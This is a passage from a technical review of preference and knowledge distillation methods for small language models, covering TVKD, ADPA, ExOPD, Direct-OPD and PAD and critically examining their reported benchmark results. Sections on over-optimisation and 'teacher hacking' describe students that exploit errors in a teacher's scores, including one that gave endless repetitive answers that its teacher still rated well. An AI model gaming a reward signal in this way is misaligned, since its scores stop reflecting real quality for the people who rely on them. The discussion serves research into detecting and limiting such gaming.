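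The main experiment used an 8B Llama teacher and a 1B Llama student. The AlpacaEval win rates below are against the ADPA student.

| Training | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX-7K | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.56 | 43.6 | 3.43 | 45.5 |
| DPO | 3.70 | 47.0 | 3.77 | 44.5 |
| SeqKD | 3.40 | 37.2 | 3.20 | 38.5 |
| VanillaKD | 3.46 | 38.9 | 3.53 | 44.1 |
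| GKD | 3.52 | 36.6 | 3.41 | 40.8 |
| DCKD | 3.55 | 36.8 | 3.51 | 50.0 |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 50.0 | 3.57 | 50.0 |
| TVKD | 3.97 | 52.2 | 3.98 | 54.9 |
| DPO teacher | 5.74 | 73.1 | 5.63 | 72.9 |

TVKD came first among the students in every column and had the best average scores from the FsfairX reward model. On MT-Bench, it beat DPO by 0.27 with DPO-MIX-7K and by 0.21 with HelpSteer2, closing 13% and 11% of the gap between the DPO student and the teacher.

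With DPO-MIX-7K, all four output-distillation methods scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning, which uses no teacher. Gao and colleagues used the same student and dataset, but in their experiments SeqKD scored 0.34 points above DPO, while here it scored 0.30 below. The judges differed, but that does not easily explain the reversal, so TVKD may have been compared with weak versions of the other methods. The GKD baseline was certainly a reduced version. Kwon and colleagues had the student write a single batch of answers in advance, so most of its training was no longer on-policy.

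On the Open LLM Leaderboard with DPO-MIX-7K, TVKD averaged 41.6 and DPO averaged 35.5, but most of that gap comes from a TruthfulQA score that is probably faulty. The DPO student scored 0.6 on TruthfulQA, while nearly every other student scored between 28 and 30. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are 44.0 for TVKD and 42.5 for DPO.

Kwon and colleagues also tried other pairs of models with DPO-MIX-7K. The scores are again from MT-Bench.

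| Teacher and student | DPO | DCKD | TVKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Danube 500M | 3.21 | 2.84 | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 1B | 3.28 | 3.07 | 3.38 |
| Llama 8B, Llama 3B | 5.08 | 4.86 | 5.19 |

TVKD again scores highest, but its advantage over DPO is much smaller, between 0.01 and 0.11. For the smallest student, the reward-model score rose from −3.03 with DPO to −1.99 with TVKD, while the MT-Bench grade hardly changed. DCKD raised that student's reward-model score almost as much, to −2.08, but lowered its MT-Bench grade.

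The table also suggests how much scores can vary for unrelated reasons. DPO does not use a teacher, so the one-billion-parameter Llama student trained with it should score about the same whichever teacher is listed beside it. On DPO-MIX-7K, it scored 3.70 in the main experiment but 3.28 here. The 0.42 difference is larger than TVKD's best lead over DPO. Kwon and colleagues do not explain it or report repeated runs with different random seeds. They graded only single-turn answers on MT-Bench, so each score is based on 80 answers, and a lead of 0.27 amounts to about 22 grade points in total.

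### Whether the values explain the gain

The best evidence that TVKD passes on information about preferences comes from a comparison of teachers. On HelpSteer2, Kwon and colleagues replaced the DPO teacher with the same model before preference training. The student's MT-Bench score fell from 3.98 to 3.73, close to the 3.77 of DPO without a teacher. With the publicly released, instruction-tuned version of the model as teacher, the student scored 3.96. This is what one would expect if the offsets carried information about preferences and a teacher without preference training had little of it to pass on.

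There is still only one run per teacher, and the 0.25 difference is smaller than the unexplained gap between the two DPO students. DCKD students also lost 0.13 points when their teacher had no preference training.

Changing the potential gives evidence in the other direction. Kwon and colleagues replaced the log-sum-exp with other quantities from the same teacher, this time training students on DPO-MIX-7K, where DPO alone had scored 3.70. The win rates are against the normal TVKD student.

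| Quantity used for the extra reward | Depends on | MT-Bench | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp of the logits (TVKD) | Prefix | 3.97 | 50.0 |
| Highest probability minus second highest | Prefix | 3.90 | 48.8 |
| Highest probability | Prefix | 3.79 | 36.1 |
| Average logit, weighted by probability | Prefix | 3.45 | 49.4 |
| Logit of the chosen token | Prefix and token | 3.61 | 37.2 |
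| Log-probability of the chosen token | Prefix and token | 3.43 | 32.5 |

The gap between the two highest probabilities measures how sure the teacher is of its next token. It has no known connection to reward, yet it did almost as well as the value function. The probability-weighted average of the logits is much closer to a value function, since adding β times the entropy of the teacher's probabilities gives exactly the V that TVKD uses. Students trained with the average logit scored 3.45, worse than DPO, although they nearly tied with TVKD in direct comparisons. If the content of the value function caused the gain, one would expect the average logit to do better than the confidence gap.

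Kwon and colleagues say the results in the last two rows are poor because the theorem does not cover extra rewards that depend on the chosen token. But the student's loss does not distinguish these rewards from the ones the theorem covers. Both kinds come entirely from the teacher and the text is fixed, so each adds one constant to each pair.

A simpler explanation is the size of the constants. The terms that depend on the token do not cancel, so their total grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the teacher's log-probability averages −1 per token, the preferred answer has 250 tokens and the rejected one has 200. With α = 0.7, the offset is −35, and a student that starts from its reference model will learn almost nothing from the pair. If the shorter answer is preferred instead, the offset is +35, and the pair keeps its full weight until the margin approaches 35. The student would then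 learn mainly from pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

The missing reference model raises a similar problem for TVKD itself. With a reference model, every margin starts at zero, so an offset of about 1 matters from the beginning. Without one, the margin is the raw difference between the log-probabilities of two whole answers. The best setting Kwon and colleagues found was β = 2. At that setting, if the student also averages −1 per token on the same two answers, the margin starts at −100, and an offset of 1 would make no difference. TVKD could then work only if the teacher's end values were much further apart than in the earlier example, or if the experiments used a reference model. The paper does not specify whether they did.

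The most useful comparison would be a run with α = 0 and everything else unchanged, which would remove the teacher but keep β and the treatment of the reference model. The lowest α that Kwon and colleagues tested was 0.1. Scores were lower at both ends of the tested range than at 0.7, which suggests that the offsets have some effect. However, Kwon and colleagues chose the best of six values of α and six of β for TVKD and do not describe a similar search for DPO.

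They also checked how often each signal gave the preferred answer the higher score. The sum of the shaping terms did so for 25.8% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for log-probabilities. They present this as an improvement, but both figures are below the 50% that guessing would give. If the 25.8% figure is right, the teacher's end values were higher for the rejected answer in about three quarters of the pairs, and TVKD reduced the weight of most of its training data.

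An error in the calculation seems at least as likely. Log-probabilities of whole answers almost never tie, so ties cannot explain a figure of 19.6%. In a related test, the log-sum-exp, the confidence gap and the average logit all scored exactly 30.23%, which would be unlikely for three such different quantities.

Two other checks add little evidence. The TVKD student's value function diverged from the teacher's only slightly less than the DPO student's did (1.202 versus 1.245). The values of the TVKD student and the teacher also rose most at the same three words about photosynthesis, but the student cannot have learned this pattern directly from the loss, because the values at those words cancel out.

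There is also some doubt about what the teacher supplied. Kwon and colleagues write in their general description of the distillation methods that they stored the teacher's 50 highest probabilities for each token, as Gao and colleagues had done, but in their description of TVKD they write that they stored the teacher's logits. If TVKD used only the 50 probabilities, it would be nearly the same as DPO. For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.98 at the end of one answer and 0.99 at the end of the other, taking their logarithms as logits gives end values of −0.02 and −0.01 with β = 1. With α = 0.7, the weight of the pair would move from 0.500 to about 0.502. Using the probabilities themselves as logits would give differences of at most 0.014, so the effect would also be small.

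Storing all the logits would avoid this but take roughly a terabyte for 7,000 pairs with 300-token answers. Storing only the 50 highest logits would take less than a gigabyte and preserve most of the log-sum-exp at low temperatures. The paper does not link to code that would show which of these approaches Kwon and colleagues used.

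## Training on the teacher's advantages and rewards

TVKD reduces the teacher's values to one number per preference pair. ADPA gives the student a score for every possible next token at every position of its answers. Several methods from 2026 use similar scores to help a student outperform its teacher. Others give the student one reward per finished answer.

### How ADPA works

Gao and colleagues start with a set of preference pairs and with a teacher and a student that can both follow instructions. Training then has four steps:

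1. The teacher trains on the pairs with DPO. Its earlier version becomes the reference model.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt in the dataset.
3. Both versions of the teacher read the student's answers. At each position, every token gets a score, which is its log-ratio under the two versions. For an optimal teacher, this is the token's advantage divided by β.
4. The student learns to favour high-scoring tokens on its own text, and also to predict the dataset's preferred answers.

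The loss is

L_ADPA = L_SFT(y_w) − γ Σ_t Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) log(π_dpo(a | s_t) / π_ref(a | s_t))

Here s_t is the prompt plus the student's own text before position t, and y_w is the preferred answer. The inner sum is the average score of the student's next token, and γ sets the weight of these scores. The rejected answers affect the student only through the teacher's DPO training.

Suppose the student has written "The capital of Australia is", and DPO has changed the teacher's probabilities as in the table. The numbers are again invented.

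| Next token | Teacher before DPO | Teacher after DPO | Log-ratio | Student | Push on the student's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.46 | 0.40 | +0.62 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.04 | −2.01 | 0.40 | −0.37 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.20 | −0.24 |

The push on each token is the student's probability for that token times the gap between the token's score and the student's average score, which is −1.08 here. This corrects all three tokens, whichever one the student wrote. A method that scored only the written token would make "Sydney" less likely without identifying "Canberra" as the replacement.

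The two versions of the teacher can score all the student's answers in advance. After that, training takes about as much compute as ordinary distillation on stored probabilities.

### Why ADPA needs an anchor

The score term contains no KL penalty and no reward for variety, so a student maximizes it by always choosing the token with the highest log-ratio. In the earlier two-token example, that student always writes Ac, which earns the full reward but ranked last when the KL penalty was included.

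With a real vocabulary, the highest-scoring token may not be sensible. Suppose DPO happens to raise the probability of a stray symbol after "The capital of Australia is" from one in a million to one in 10,000. The symbol's log-ratio is 4.61, ten times that of "Canberra", although the teacher would almost never write it. The symbol does no harm at first, because the push on a token is proportional to the student's probability for it, but the push grows as the symbol becomes more likely.

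To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rely on the supervised term, L_SFT, which becomes very large if the student stops predicting the preferred answers. But it constrains the student's own answers indirectly, because it applies to the dataset's text, while the scores apply to the student's. The two act on the same predictions only where both answers begin with the same words. Elsewhere, the supervised term affects the student's answers through the network weights that all positions share.

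Where the two terms meet and count each token equally, the best probability for the preferred answer's next token is 1/(γ × gap), up to 1. The gap is the highest log-ratio minus that token's own. For "Canberra" and the stray symbol, the gap is 4.15, so the best probability for "Canberra" is 24% with γ = 1 and 8% with γ = 3.

A shortcut in the implementation probably reduces the problem. Gao and colleagues stored scores only for the teacher's 50 most likely tokens. If one of these was not in the reference model's top 50, they used the lowest probability in the reference model's list instead, which limits extreme log-ratios. But the sum omits tokens that DPO pushed out of the teacher's top 50, so the student gets no penalty for some of the tokens that preference training discouraged most.

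Over-optimisation still occurred. Gao and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.5 to 5 with a 1.8-billion-parameter student. Up to γ = 3, the student's FsfairX score rose, and so did the share of pairs in which the student assigned the preferred answer a higher probability. The FsfairX score fell at γ = 5, the only higher value tested, so the turning point is uncertain. FsfairX is also only a reward model, but it had no part in the loss, so a fall in its score is a useful warning that the student has begun to exploit the scores used in training.

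### Removing the reference model

An ablation by Gao and colleagues comes closest to comparing value signals with output signals. They kept the DPO teacher, the student's answers and the supervised term, but replaced the log-ratio with the teacher's plain log-probability. Win rates are measured against the full ADPA student.

| Student | Win rate without reference (%) | MT-Bench, full ADPA | MT-Bench without reference |
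|---|---|---|---|
| Danube 500M | 31.6 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| Danube 1.8B | 36.6 | 4.12 | 3.78 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 46.2 | 4.53 | 4.45 |

All three students did worse on both measures. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the standard error of a win rate is just under 2 points. The two small students' losses are far beyond sampling noise in the test, while the seven-billion-parameter student's loss is borderline. This fits the idea that log-ratios remove the teacher's habits and keep the effect of preference training.

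But the losing method is a weakened form of output distillation, because maximising the teacher's average log-probability trains the student to always choose the teacher's single most likely token. Reverse KL adds a term that rewards the student for keeping its probabilities spread out, so the best student matches the teacher. Gao and colleagues did not test reverse KL on the student's answers. They also do not report retuning γ for the ablation, although plain log-probabilities usually vary much more than log-ratios and so would need a smaller γ.

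The ablation therefore shows that log-ratios are better rewards than log-probabilities, but not whether training on log-ratio rewards is better than properly copying the teacher's distribution on the same text.

### The same scores in other forms

Gao and colleagues also used the log-ratios as rewards for PPO. One student received the sum of its log-ratios at the end of each answer, and another received each log-ratio immediately after the corresponding token. The total reward was the same, but the first student had a win rate of 27.7% against ADPA and the second had 40.0%, so more precise timing seems to have helped. The remaining gap to ADPA is harder to interpret, because ADPA scores tokens the student did not write and avoids reinforcement learning on fresh text, which can be unstable.

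Two other variants turned the scores into a target for the student to copy. One trained the student to predict the highest-scoring token at each position and had a win rate of 41.8% against ADPA. It lacks ADPA's protection against stray symbols, because training on a target token produces a large update even when the student gives that token a very low probability.

The student trained on the other target, the softmax of the advantages, had a win rate of only 28.2%. Gao and colleagues say that the softmax blurs the teacher's preferences, but the formula suggests a more specific fault. Under their definition of the advantage, A, the teacher's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(A/β). A plain softmax of A leaves out both the reference model and the division by β. If β was 0.05, as in the teacher's training, a token that DPO made 100 times as likely would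 get only 1.26 times the weight of an unchanged token, and the student would learn to choose almost at random. The low win rate is therefore better evidence of a faulty target than of a weakness in copying.

The choice of text mattered as much as the form of the scores. The researchers trained 1.8-billion-parameter students with other text in place of the student's answers and compared them with the standard student. Their win rate was 30.5% with the teacher's answers and 30.6% with the dataset's preferred answers, but 49.1% with its rejected answers.

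Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the training text and the text a student writes when deployed. That explanation does not cover the rejected answers, which the student did not write either. Perhaps the scores are most useful on flawed text, where the teacher has something to correct. DCKD also depended on flawed text. Students trained without the rejected answers won only 38% to 40% of comparisons with students trained on the full version.

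### ADPA compared with copying

The table gives MT-Bench scores for all four students that Gao and colleagues trained on DPO-MIX-7K. ADPA+ first trains the student with DCKD, then has it generate new answers and continues training with ADPA.

| Student | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube 500M | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| Danube 1.8B | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 |
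| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 |

ADPA clearly outscored DCKD only for the 1B student. DCKD clearly outscored ADPA for the largest student, and did so by a smaller margin for the smallest, the 500M student. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, ADPA was ahead by 0.18 for the 1B student and 0.10 for the 500M student, and level with DCKD for the other two.

Direct comparisons on AlpacaEval favour ADPA much more strongly. It beat DCKD in seven of the eight combinations of student and dataset, usually winning 60% to 68% of the time. Even the seven-billion-parameter DCKD student, which scored much higher on MT-Bench, won only 32.5% of comparisons with ADPA. The two benchmarks use different questions, and the win rates are not corrected for answer length. Gao and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so it is unclear whether length explains the conflict.

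ADPA+ had the highest MT-Bench score of these methods in all eight combinations, ahead of the better of DCKD and ADPA by 0.06 to 0.45. Copying and advantages may complement each other, with copying giving the student general competence and advantages then sharpening its preferences. But ADPA+ students also trained for longer and on better self-generated answers. It would be fairer to compare them with students that went through two rounds of DCKD.

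ADPA's advantage over methods without a teacher is also uncertain. For the one-billion-parameter student on DPO-MIX-7K, it scored 0.48 above DPO but only 0.20 above WPO, a reweighted version of DPO that needs no teacher. When Kwon and colleagues reran ADPA with the same models and data but another judge, its lead over DPO was 0.03. On HelpSteer2, ADPA led DPO by 0.24 in the original paper but trailed it by 0.20 in the rerun. ADPA still won slightly more than half of its direct comparisons with DPO in the rerun, so its students may be a little better, but the rerun did not reproduce the original margin.

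### Going beyond the teacher

Reverse KL on the student's text gives the teacher's implicit reward and the KL penalty equal weight. Yang and colleagues add a factor λ to the reward:

maximise λ × (average log(π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))) − KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_T is the teacher. With λ = 1, the best student is the teacher itself. With λ above 1, a setting they call ExOPD, the best student continues past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference model to the teacher:

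log π = log π_T + (λ − 1)(log π_T − log π_ref) + constant

For an optimal teacher and its own reference model, extrapolation has the same effect as retraining the teacher with β divided by λ. In the two-token example, λ = 1.25 raises the average reward from 1.462 to 1.555 and the KL divergence from the reference model from 0.222 to 0.326, so the new student scores slightly worse on the teacher's own objective (1.229 against 1.240). Extrapolation adds no information about the reward, but it can help if the teacher's training stopped early or kept the teacher too close to its reference, or if the student is evaluated only on reward, as in accuracy tests.

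Yang and colleagues report the following average accuracies on four mathematics competitions. They used λ = 1.25.

| Student and teacher | Before | Trained on teacher's text | Reverse KL on own text | ExOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, same-size specialist | 15.4 | not tested | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| 4B, 30B teacher | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.7B, 30B teacher | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |

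The student whose teacher was the same size overtook that teacher after 50 training steps. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so extrapolation was the quicker way to improve. For the students of the larger teacher, switching from the teacher's text to reverse KL on their own text added 9.6 and 7.5 points, and extrapolation then added another 2.3 and 2.7. Most of their improvement therefore came from a better way of copying the teacher's outputs.

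With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, the reference in the log-ratio was the student's starting model, so the log-ratio mixed the effect of the teacher's training with every other difference between a large and a small model. In a test with four-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using the teachers' true reference model gave a cleaner estimate of the advantage and improved ExOPD further on both mathematics and programming.

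### Extreme log-ratios

Raising λ to 1.5 lowered accuracy in some of Yang and colleagues' tests, and answers grew longer as λ increased. They suspect that the student exploits tokens whose log-ratios are large because of errors in the teacher.

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the teacher gives it one in 1,000, and both models give all other tokens the same relative probabilities. The extrapolated target then gives the token a probability of 0.6% with λ = 1.25, 3% with λ = 1.5 and 50% with λ = 2. If the teacher's increase was a quirk of its training, the student would learn a greatly magnified version of it.

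*REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates less where the student and teacher disagree. It shrinks only the extra reward from extrapolation and keeps the ordinary distillation signal at full strength. About half of the extra reward remains when the teacher's probability for a token is 10% higher than the student's, and less than 1% remains when it is 30% higher. The method also reduces extrapolation for a whole batch when the batch's log-ratios are unusually large.

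In mathematics, REOPD barely beat ExOPD with λ = 1.25 (47.66% against 47.47%, or about seven more correct answers out of 3,840). In programming, REOPD scored 63.45%, ExOPD 61.72%, and distillation without extrapolation 62.55%. Extrapolation with λ = 1.25 therefore made the programming student worse here, although it had helped in Yang and colleagues' similar experiment. A fixed λ of 1.5 did slightly better than REOPD, at 63.60%, so REOPD's main benefit may be that developers don't have to search for the right λ in each domain.

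Fang and colleagues' method, D²-OPD, puts a hard limit on the target's KL divergence from the teacher at every position. This also limits how much probability the target can give to tokens the teacher rarely uses. A four-billion-parameter student trained this way with an eight-billion-parameter teacher averaged 47.2% on three mathematics tests, 19.6 points above reverse KL and 9.5 above the best competing method. The gain is not due to the limit alone, because D²-OPD also uses forward KL and combines two reference models, and removing any of these components lowered the scores.

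### Transferring only what training changed

Direct-OPD, the method of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, anchors the student to its own starting point, so it can use a teacher weaker than the student. In one experiment, the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The student had seven billion parameters and already scored 56.7%. Copying the teacher by reverse KL lowered the student's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. A four-billion-parameter student improved from 72.5% to 77.6% with Direct-OPD.

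This is strong evidence that a log-ratio can contain useful information that the teacher's plain outputs do not. The outputs combine what the teacher learned from the reward with the limits of a small model, and the log-ratio separates the two. But here the teacher is smaller than the student, whereas usually the teacher is larger and the student benefits from copying its general competence.

*Waypoint-OPD* compares Direct-OPD with reverse KL when the teacher starts out ahead of its students. The teacher, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. Its students, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, began between 26% and 28%. Direct-OPD beat reverse KL by 1.4 to 4.7 points in mathematics and by 4.4 to 6.7 points in programming. So log-ratios can help even when the teacher is much better than the student, although all these students were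 larger than their teacher.

Later work found smaller gains on fresh problems. In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose the saved version of each student that did best on AIME 2024 and 2025, then tested it on 93 other competition problems. The table shows gains in percentage points with the same 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The last column shows their own method, S²D-OPD.

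| Student | Direct-OPD, tests used for selection | Direct-OPD, other problems | S²D-OPD, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

S²D-OPD addresses a limitation of the log-ratio, which measures only relative change. A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gets the same score as one that rises from two in a million to four in a million, although only the first change affects what the teacher writes. Zhao and colleagues measure how far apart the teacher's two distributions are at each position and train on the 10% of positions where they differ most. Across eight combinations of teacher and student, this improved on Direct-OPD by an average of 0.95 points. A student trained only on the positions with the smallest differences fell below its starting level and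 eventually collapsed.

*Waypoint-OPD* corrects for a different weakness by saving a third version of the teacher from the middle of its reinforcement learning. The method ignores the log-ratio at positions where the first and second halves of training changed the teacher's preferences in opposite directions, and reduces its weight where the changes partly agree. This improved on Direct-OPD by 1.2 to 2.7 points in all six combinations of student and subject.

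Direct-OPD can also over-optimise if the penalty for leaving the student's starting point is too weak. The student then drifts towards text to which both versions of the teacher assign low probability, where the log-ratio is large but unreliable. A high average score during training is therefore not by itself evidence of improvement. In one comparison, training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved a student further in the teacher's direction than a limit of 2,000 did, but resulted in lower accuracy (45.6% against 48.8%). To limit over-optimisation, the researchers use short training answers and adjust the penalty, raising it by 1% when the average score in a batch is positive and lowering it by 1% when the average is negative.

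Nearly all the tests of ExOPD, Direct-OPD and their successors are in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The teachers learned from those checks, not from preference pairs. A DPO teacher's log-ratios reflect judgements about tone, length and helpfulness, which are noisier than program checks, and the training data contain no correct answers to check them against. The main evidence that such log-ratios help a small student still comes from ADPA.

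### Rewards for whole answers

Fisch and colleagues' reward model distillation trains the student so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as a reward model's. For two answers y_1 and y_2, the loss is

( [r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)] − β [log(π_θ(y_1 | x)/π_ref(y_1 | x)) − log(π_θ(y_2 | x)/π_ref(y_2 | x))] )²

Unlike DPO, this gives the student's margin a finite target. Fisch and colleagues also describe a cautious version that uses several reward models to guard against errors in any one of them. They found that their approach made students more robust to biased preference labels.

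Small students have gained little from this method in ordinary conditions. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, it scored below DPO on MT-Bench in five of eight cases. It may be more useful for protecting a student from bad labels than for closing the gap to a teacher.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, present Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD), which trains the student to rank answers as the teacher does:

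1. The student writes four answers to a prompt.
2. The teacher scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, combined with the probability of choosing that answer in a multiple-choice question that lists all four.
3. The scores are turned into a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings.
4. The student's own average log-probabilities imply another set of ranking probabilities, and training brings these closer to the teacher's.

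The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The DPO students learned from the teacher's choice of the better answer.

| Training | Gemma, 9B teacher, 2B student | Llama, 8B teacher, 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.51 | 27.82 |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 41.67 | 29.11 |
| SeqKD | 42.91 | 29.48 |
| Reverse KL on the student's text | 42.97 | 30.05 |
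| DPO | 43.77 | 31.42 |
| PAD with only the teacher's top ranking | 46.13 | 32.71 |
| PAD | 49.62 | 33.61 |
| Teacher | 55.27 | 37.01 |

Every method that used the teacher's judgements beat every method that copied its outputs. The comparison with reverse KL is especially useful because both it and PAD train on the student's own text. Learning how strongly the teacher preferred each ranking added 3.5 points for the Gemma student and 0.9 for the Llama student. The differences on MT-Bench were small. In the Gemma experiments, SeqKD scored 6.88, PAD 7.02 and the teacher 6.99.

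PAD's success does not mean that a teacher's probabilities are good rewards. Without the multiple-choice question, the Gemma student reached only 41.59%, less than with reverse KL. With no reference model to correct for the teacher's biases, common phrasing scores too highly. Gu and colleagues give the example of "pros and cons", which is more common than "cons and pros" but means the same. The best mixture gave the multiple-choice question 80% of the weight, so PAD mostly used the teacher as a judge.

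The choice of teacher mattered far more than the method. When the Llama student learned from the Gemma teacher instead of the Llama one, its win rate rose by 18 points with both DPO and PAD. With either teacher, PAD was only two to three points better than DPO.

*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines copying with a reward model for questions that have a definite answer. The teacher answers each question several times, and an answer that appears in more than 70% of attempts counts as correct. The student first trains on the teacher's solutions that reach this answer. A copy of the student then becomes a reward model by learning to rank the student's correct solutions above its incorrect ones and the teacher's correct solutions above the student's. Finally, the student trains with PPO on this reward.

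On school mathematics problems and a broad test of knowledge, the students did better than with supervised training alone, and some outperformed their teachers. The rewards come from agreement with the teacher's usual answer, not from its value function, so a student is penalised for being right when the teacher is consistently wrong. Training the reward model to rank teacher solutions above student ones is also risky, because it could learn to do so by recognising the teacher's style. The method would need another source of rewards for open-ended requests, which have no final answer to extract and count.

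### Teacher hacking

Students can over-optimise a teacher even when they only copy it. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) showed this with three models in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. An "oracle" model represented the behaviour developers want, a teacher learned imperfectly from the oracle, and a student learned from the teacher. With a fixed set of training text, the student kept getting closer to the teacher but eventually moved further from the oracle, because it was learning the teacher's errors.

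Developers normally have no oracle to compare with, but there was a warning sign in the experiments. In healthy training, the student's distance from the teacher shrank as a power law in the number of training steps. When hacking began, the distance stopped following that curve. Generating new text during training largely prevented hacking, which the researchers attributed mainly to the variety of the data.

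ADPA trains on a single batch of stored answers, so it might also help to have the student write new answers between passes and the two versions of the teacher score them. The log-ratio could still be wrong on the new answers, so a developer would still need people or an independent judge to grade a sample of the student's answers, and should stop training when those grades fall while the teacher's scores keep rising.

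## Where the student's limits change the answer

A small student cannot copy its teacher perfectly, and its training determines which errors it makes. Copying losses measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, which may barely reflect how much harm an error does. A teacher might give "Canberra, naturally" and "Sydney" the same low probability after "The capital of Australia is". Copying would discourage both equally, though only "Sydney" makes the answer wrong. The teacher's value function would rate "Sydney" lower, so a student trained on it could use its limited capacity to avoid the more harmful errors.

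### Copying choices or counting their cost

This argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's behaviour. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In this method, the learner performs the task, the expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. They used it to train programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

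DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how this could go wrong for a car learning to drive beside a cliff. Once the car has left the edge, the expert becomes very easy to imitate, because it would go straight on. A learner that aims only at agreement might therefore learn to drive off the cliff. Cui and colleagues' student failed in a similar way, giving endless repetitive answers that scored well with its teacher.

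Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe, records costs:

1. The learner performs the task until a randomly chosen moment.
2. It tries some action, and the expert then takes over and finishes the task.
3. The total cost from that moment on becomes the score of the action.
4. The learner trains on all the scores so far to choose cheap actions, and the cycle repeats.

With the sign reversed, this score is the teacher's action value. If you add up the teacher's advantages for the tokens in each of the student's own answers, then average over answers, you get exactly the student's average reward minus the teacher's. The argument rests on this standard identity, which Ross and Bagnell prove in their appendix. If the teacher's advantage averages −0.001 per token on the student's answers, and those answers are 300 tokens long, the student's average reward is 0.3 below the teacher's. *Convergence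 of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that DAgger is the special case in which an action's cost is its distance from the expert's action.

The drawback is that AggreVaTe may need a whole run of the task to get one score, while DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest copying the teacher first and refining with the scores afterwards, and ADPA+ follows the same order.

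Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a starker example in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A human stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the human does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by knocking the blocks over every time, because the human never takes ten seconds to stack them.

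Reverse KL is one of those measures. If the human stacked slowly once in 10,000 tries, the robot with the lowest reverse KL would fail 99.8% of the time. Adding a reward does not help if the robot must also stay close to a model that almost never stacks slowly. Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as the outcome or a rater's score for each action. For a language model, that suggests using a reward model or a judge, which can give a high score to a plain, correct answer that the teacher would never have written. Log-ratios are a poor substitute because they are least reliable on text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

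### Openings the student cannot finish

The teacher's value for a partial answer assumes that the teacher will write the rest. Ross and Bagnell point out that this kind of assumption can mislead their own algorithm, AggreVaTe. Suppose two roads lead to a goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer one with no cliffs. The expert drives the ridge safely. The learner can't be trained to stay on the ridge, but it could be trained to drive the longer road. AggreVaTe would still send the learner to the ridge, because the expert's costs are lower there.

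A strong teacher's best approach to a question is probably often a poor one for a small language model. When a user asks why a program crashes, the teacher may do best by tracing the code line by line. A small student that begins the same way may lose track, in which case it would have done better to name the most common cause.

The identity about advantages still holds in these cases, but judging each choice by its own advantage alone causes problems. Turning onto the ridge loses no value at the fork, since the expert would drive it safely. The loss appears only when the learner steers badly later. A learner that counted those later losses against the earlier turn would take the longer road. ADPA does not do this, because it scores each token separately on stored text.

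Another remedy is to have the learner finish the task instead of the expert. In a second algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, the expert acts until it reaches some situation, then the learner tries an action there and completes the task. The scores are therefore the learner's own values. However, the guarantee covers only policies that visit roughly the same situations as the expert.

### Scoring the teacher's advice by the student's prospects

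Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, bring this idea to language models with Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD). The teacher proposes tokens, and the method scores each one by how much it would raise the student's expected reward if the student then finished the answer. Writing A_S for the student's own advantage, training maximises

average over the student's text and the teacher's tokens a of [ A_S(s, a) × log π_θ(a | s) ]

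If A_S were 1, this would be ordinary forward-KL distillation. The weights make the student copy the teacher's helpful suggestions and avoid the harmful ones. Song and Zheng describe an earlier method with the same abbreviation but without this scoring.

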